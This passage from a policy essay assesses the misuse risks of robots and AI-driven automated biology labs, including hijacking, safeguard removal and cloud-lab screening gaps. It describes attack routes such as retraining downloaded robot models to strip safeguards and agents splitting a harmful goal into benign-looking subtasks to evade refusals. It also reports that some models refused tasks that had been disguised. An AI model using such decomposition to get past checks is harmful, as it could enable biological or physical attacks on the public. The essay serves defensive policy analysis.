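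How reliable robots would have to be for their misuse to matter depends on how many the attacker has. An attacker with only one needs it to be about as dependable as a human accomplice, and the models in Butter-Bench fell well short of that. An attacker with 1,000 robots could accept a much lower success rate, since a 10% chance per robot would still mean about 100 successes. Robots could therefore become useful for a mass attack before they are good enough for most customers.

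Customers limit that risk because they are unlikely to buy such unreliable robots. Large numbers of humanoids will therefore probably arrive only after their skills improve, and the two dangers will grow together. But manufacturers may sell robots with weak skills and improve them later with software updates. A household could then own a much more capable robot than the one regulators assessed.

General-purpose models are improving quickly at controlling robots, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that they can still make serious errors in perceiving a room. Such errors may also cause an attacker's task to fail, so better perception will help attackers as well as owners.

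AI can also make people better at operating robots. In Project Fetch, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic split eight employees with little robotics experience into two teams and asked them to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

Two teams of four are too few to establish how large the effect is in general. Still, much of their work was connecting to an unfamiliar machine and its sensors, which a hijacker would also have to do. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the DJI vacuum communicated with its servers. The AI helped him reach thousands of robots but didn't control any of them, so a jailbreak defense on the robot wouldn't have made a difference. Limits on how much a chatbot helps with hacking might have,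 if the chatbot could distinguish an intruder from an owner who wants to steer a vacuum with a game controller.

A good measure of this kind of skill would be how long a novice using AI needs to take control of an unfamiliar commercial robot. If that time fell from weeks to an afternoon, many more people could attempt an attack, and the assumed two attempts a year per 100,000 robots would be too low. Ten times as many attempts would cut the break-even figure from 850 million robots to 85 million.

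### When owners can remove the safeguards

Some developers publish robot models that anyone can download. OpenVLA came out in 2024, and the company Physical Intelligence released the weights of its π0 model in 2025. Retraining can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, but many robot models have few to remove because their developers trained them to copy movements, not to judge whether a request is harmful.

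Downloadable models don't yet add much danger on their own, because their users face the same limits of skill as everyone else. They would matter more if one could do an unfamiliar job about as well as the best closed model, on a robot an ordinary person can afford. A G1 costs about $20,000, less than many cars. If general-purpose models replace specialized ones in robotics, downloadable robot control may trail the best closed models by only months, as downloadable chatbots do.

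Jailbreak defenses would then protect people mainly from strangers who attack a robot, while limits built into the hardware would also restrain most owners. A motor that can't push hard enough to break a bone is safer whatever model controls it. Software limits offer less protection. For example, a hijacker with full control of the G1 could switch off its collision detection. But a robot has to be strong to lift a patient or carry heavy boxes, so manufacturers can't make all useful robots harmless by limiting their strength.

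### Police and military robots

A police force or an army may misuse robots it lawfully owns without any jailbreak, because the robots are built to follow its orders. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot. In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed themselves about a week later after public protests. People disagree about whether either use would be misuse, and making the robots more obedient or better protected wouldn't have resolved that disagreement.

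Legal limits are more likely to work than training a model to refuse unlawful orders, because a government that buys robots can usually choose the software and may regard refusals as a defect. Such limits include rules on when robots may use force, records that officials can't alter, and a requirement that more than one person approve an attack. The number to watch is how many armed robots a few people can command without anyone else's agreement, because the coup that Alt and colleagues fear would depend on it.

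Hackers can also target these robots. Spanish researchers found three serious flaws in the control software of the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it without logging in, and another flaw would let an attacker on the local network stop the real operator from taking back control. Spain's cybersecurity agency knew of no fix. If someone hijacked an armed robot this way, they would not need to prompt its AI model, and the weapon would make even one robot far more dangerous than an ordinary robot dog.

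## What changes when robots can do laboratory work?

A robot that does biology experiments could harm people who never come near it. A chatbot can explain a laboratory procedure, but a novice still has to carry it out by hand. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only about 5% of the novices who had AI completed the core tasks. If a robot raised the chance of completing the laboratory stage of an attack from 5% to 50% (an invented figure) and nothing else changed, the attack would be ten times as likely to succeed.

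If robots could do laboratory work, robot misuse and dangerous information would be parts of the same problem, because a model that can describe a dangerous procedure could also use a robot to carry it out.

### OpenAI's threshold for a model that runs the equipment

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already covers this case. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to equipment, it can complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or new threat "without human intervention".

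OpenAI associates the Critical level with millions of deaths. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The second route depends on the equipment as well as the model, so a model that falls short today could reach the threshold next year without changing, if someone builds a better laboratory and connects the model to it. The words "without human intervention" also leave a gap because, read literally, they exclude a laboratory where technicians load the machines, even if the technicians don't know what they are helping to make.

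OpenAI may have to act before anyone proves that a model can run the whole cycle. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its Astra model. That decision concerned hacking, but the same standard in biology would put the burden on OpenAI to show that a model can't do the work.

*The Case for Physical AI Safety*, by Häon and Stocking of the Physical AI Safety Institute, argues that a model inside a capable robot could gather the parts of a weapon, assemble it and place it in a crowded area without any human help. OpenAI's threshold covers only production, which could all happen inside one building, whereas this scenario also requires a robot that can obtain materials and move around in public. Häon and Stocking concede that it would currently be easier for an AI system to persuade people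 to do these things. An automated laboratory that meets OpenAI's definition is therefore likely to arrive well before the robot they describe.

### What automated laboratories can do

Most laboratory automation consists of fixed machines that each do one job, such as dispensing liquid, keeping samples warm or measuring light. A track or a simple arm moves standard plastic plates between them. The machines need little dexterity because engineers design the workspace to suit them.

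A cloud laboratory rents out such machines over the internet. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes the process. The customer opens an account, plans an experiment in the provider's software, and either sends samples or uses the provider's own. The software translates the plan into instructions for the machines, which run the experiment. The customer then receives the data and sometimes the products.

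Few such laboratories exist. RAND, a US research organization, published an overview of 15 of them in April 2025 because it was concerned about their misuse, according to its *Terrorism Risk Management* page. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay by a biosecurity researcher, argues that most of those 15 serve only their owners and that outside customers can choose from just a handful. Contracts with Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the main providers, reportedly start above $250,000 a year, and new customers have to work with its staff to get an experiment running.

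The best-documented case of an AI model directing a cloud laboratory is a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find a cheaper way to make a fluorescent protein in a mixture without living cells. GPT-5 proposed the mixtures, Ginkgo's machines in Boston tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds over six months, the protein cost $422 per gram, down from the previous best of $698.

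Two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws. One exceeded the permitted volume, and in the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well. This error rate of 0.4% reflects both the model and a software filter, which had already rejected designs that the laboratory could not run. The team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail this check.

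People also did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the machines, prepared and loaded the materials, and changed some of the solutions when the machines couldn't dispense them accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the project needed human oversight and that the result covers one protein in one system. Growing a virus would be a very different task because it requires living cells.

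Other models have since written the machine instructions themselves. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to program a liquid-handling robot for a routine procedure that joins pieces of DNA. Two scored perfectly in all ten attempts. Nine human experts, who had up to five hours and no AI help, averaged 20%. An older model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, also programmed a real robot in three experiments with harmless DNA, and all three worked. A person set up the robot, told the model where everything was and passed on any error messages.

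The human score is low partly because the task requires both biology and programming, and few people are good at both. A model that writes the program therefore removes one reason to employ a specialist, which is why the result matters for misuse. If a system combined this ability with GPT-5's experimental planning, people would mainly have to do the physical preparation.

### General-purpose robots at the bench

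General-purpose robots might take over physical preparation. They would use the bottles, dishes and doors of an ordinary laboratory, so nobody would have to rebuild the room around them. They could also load the fixed machines.

In *WetRobo*, Oikawa, Endo and colleagues (2026) tested how close robots are to doing laboratory work. They gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a robot arm and single-sentence instructions such as "Open the incubator door." Codex looked through cameras, wrote its own control programs and revised them when they failed.

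Codex got the arm to lift the lid of a Petri dish, and to remove a bottle cap in two laboratories. It took 62 minutes in one laboratory and 49 in the other to get the arm to grip the cap for the first time, which a person could do in a second. Codex opened the incubator door in one laboratory, but in the other it couldn't line up the arm reliably, so it stopped before touching the door.

The comparison with a trained robot model is more worrying than these times are. The team further trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on 25 demonstrations of the cap task. It succeeded in the laboratory where they recorded the demonstrations but failed in the other. Codex adapted to both without local training. If later agents need minutes instead of an hour, an unfamiliar laboratory will be much less of an obstacle.

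| Test | Type of machine | What the AI did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Fixed automation | Planned experiments and interpreted results | Wrote machine instructions; prepared and loaded materials | 2 of 480 plate designs flawed |
| Liu and colleagues, real robot | Fixed automation | Wrote machine instructions | Set up the robot and reported errors | 3 of 3 experiments worked |
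| Oikawa and colleagues | General-purpose arm | Wrote and revised control programs | Assembled the equipment and gave the task | Cap removed in 2 of 2 laboratories; door opened in 1 of 2 |

None of these systems comes close to OpenAI's equipment threshold, which requires a full production cycle without human help. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, finds that AI agents are increasingly good at long plans and directing machines but still struggle with delicate handwork, unclear physical feedback and unexpected problems. *Safe-SDL* (2026) adds that written procedures in biology often leave out knowledge that trained people take for granted, which an AI system may miss.

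For now, automation helps people with laboratory training more than novices, because novices usually can't tell when a machine's result makes no sense. The early danger is that a small skilled group could do the work of a larger one, with fewer people who might object or report it.

### Who checks an order

Several safeguards can stop a dangerous experiment at a cloud laboratory, though none is complete. The laboratory can check who the customer is and review the planned work. DNA manufacturers can screen orders, and staff who handle the materials may notice something wrong.

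Customer checks vary in thoroughness. Brockmann and colleagues report that a cloud laboratory generally asks for personal details, a company or university affiliation, and payment information. They warn that limited screening might not deter a determined customer who can hide their identity and intentions.

*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* is somewhat reassuring because a provider that spends weeks helping a customer will ask what the experiment is for. But this protection depends on the service being inconvenient. If providers make ordering easier, as they want to, they will have fewer of these conversations unless they deliberately keep them.

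*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that DNA screening could miss a newly designed threat that doesn't resemble a known one. It proposes that a separate AI system predict what the ordered material would do. It also says that securing cloud laboratories may not be enough if people can use unregulated equipment elsewhere. A laboratory that owns its machines has no cloud provider to question its work, though it may still have to buy DNA from a company that screens orders.

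Existing automated checks mostly test whether an experiment will run. Ginkgo's filter rejected designs that its machines couldn't carry out. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) presents software that catches wrong volumes and positions in a simulation before the machines start. The paper proposes flagging work that involves making new DNA and sending it for biosecurity screening, but only as a future extension. Part of the software needed for this is already in place, since it reads every step before the machines carry it out.

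Another gap is that the customer and the machines may be in different countries. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) reports proposals for standard customer checks and a security consortium of cloud laboratories, modeled on the one gene synthesis companies set up. Governments also control exports of pathogens, certain equipment and some technical data. Brockmann and colleagues note that many cloud laboratory results could be exempt as basic research, and that new companies often don't know the rules apply to them.

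Brockmann and colleagues conclude that, even with these gaps, misuse of a cloud laboratory would probably help only with development and testing, because large-scale production would be hard to hide and the attacker would still have to turn the result into a weapon. They also expect customers to need laboratory experience for some time, to set sensible goals and recognize likely failures.

### Whether this is robot safety or biosecurity

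One answer is that this is a biosecurity problem and doesn't justify funding a separate field of robot jailbreak research. A customer who orders a dangerous experiment doesn't need to hijack the machines, because they already carry out customers' orders. People who know which materials and procedures are dangerous are best placed to stop the experiment. A guardrail that keeps a robot dog from running into someone wouldn't help, but DNA screening works whether a person or a machine handles the liquid.

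This answer also avoids double counting. The deaths at stake come from epidemics, which the biological forecasts already cover. A funder who counts them again as a benefit of robot safety work would greatly overstate the value of that work.

Even the risk of hacking doesn't clearly change how much safety effort robot jailbreak research deserves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that an attacker who broke into a laboratory's control software could secretly change temperatures or concentrations, ruining years of research or damaging equipment. As with robot fleets, preventing this is mostly a job for computer security specialists.

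The opposing argument is that safeguards on dangerous information were built for conversations. A model may refuse to explain how to make something dangerous but agree to each of the small tasks involved, because each looks harmless. For example, moving a drop of liquid between wells is the same movement in a vaccine laboratory as in a weapons program.

Evidence from 2026 supports part of this argument. In ABC-Bench, three recent models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, refused every version of one design task, even though the researchers had worded it to hide its harmful purpose. On the robot task, only GPT-5.4 ever refused, and only rarely. Agreeing was reasonable, because the procedure is routine and refusing it would block a great deal of ordinary biology. But this means refusals can't be the main safeguard at the level of single machine steps.

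*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) reports that AI agents built for biology can fail to refuse harmful requests that their underlying models refuse when asked directly. The agent divides a goal into smaller tasks, and the harmful purpose may no longer be visible in any of them. This can happen without a clever attacker because such agents normally divide goals this way.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) predicts that agents will coordinate more of these workflows from start to finish, including the laboratory automation. A safeguard would then have to assess the whole series of steps and what it produces. RoboGuard already does something similar for robots by checking whole plans against a map of the room. A laboratory version would track materials instead of people and doorways. *Semantic Representation* suggests a similar approach, with software tracking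 what each sample contains as machines combine samples.

But biologists would have to write the rules, and the check would belong in the laboratory's ordering system, where it could also cover plans written by people. So the first answer is mostly right for fixed automation. A biosecurity team could hire someone who has built guardrails for robots, and funders wouldn't need to support robot jailbreak research as a whole.

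General-purpose robots make the second answer stronger. When a robot arm works in a private laboratory, there may be no provider, no order to review and no technician who might become suspicious. The safety rules in WetRobo, for example, cover things like where the arm may go, how far it may move in one step and how to hold an open container. They would protect the equipment and perhaps the people nearby, but they don't include a check on what the container holds.

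In such a laboratory, the model's refusal and a check on the robot's plan could be the main safeguards left after the DNA order. Research on making them hard to bypass would then be both robot jailbreak research and biosecurity research. Alt and colleagues are already looking for biosecurity partners to test such systems, and they list a laboratory robot that makes and releases hazardous compounds among their concerns. That work will become more urgent if a general-purpose robot can complete a whole procedure in an unfamiliar laboratory. However, an owner who runs a downloaded model could remove both safeguards, so controls on DNA and other materials would still matter more.
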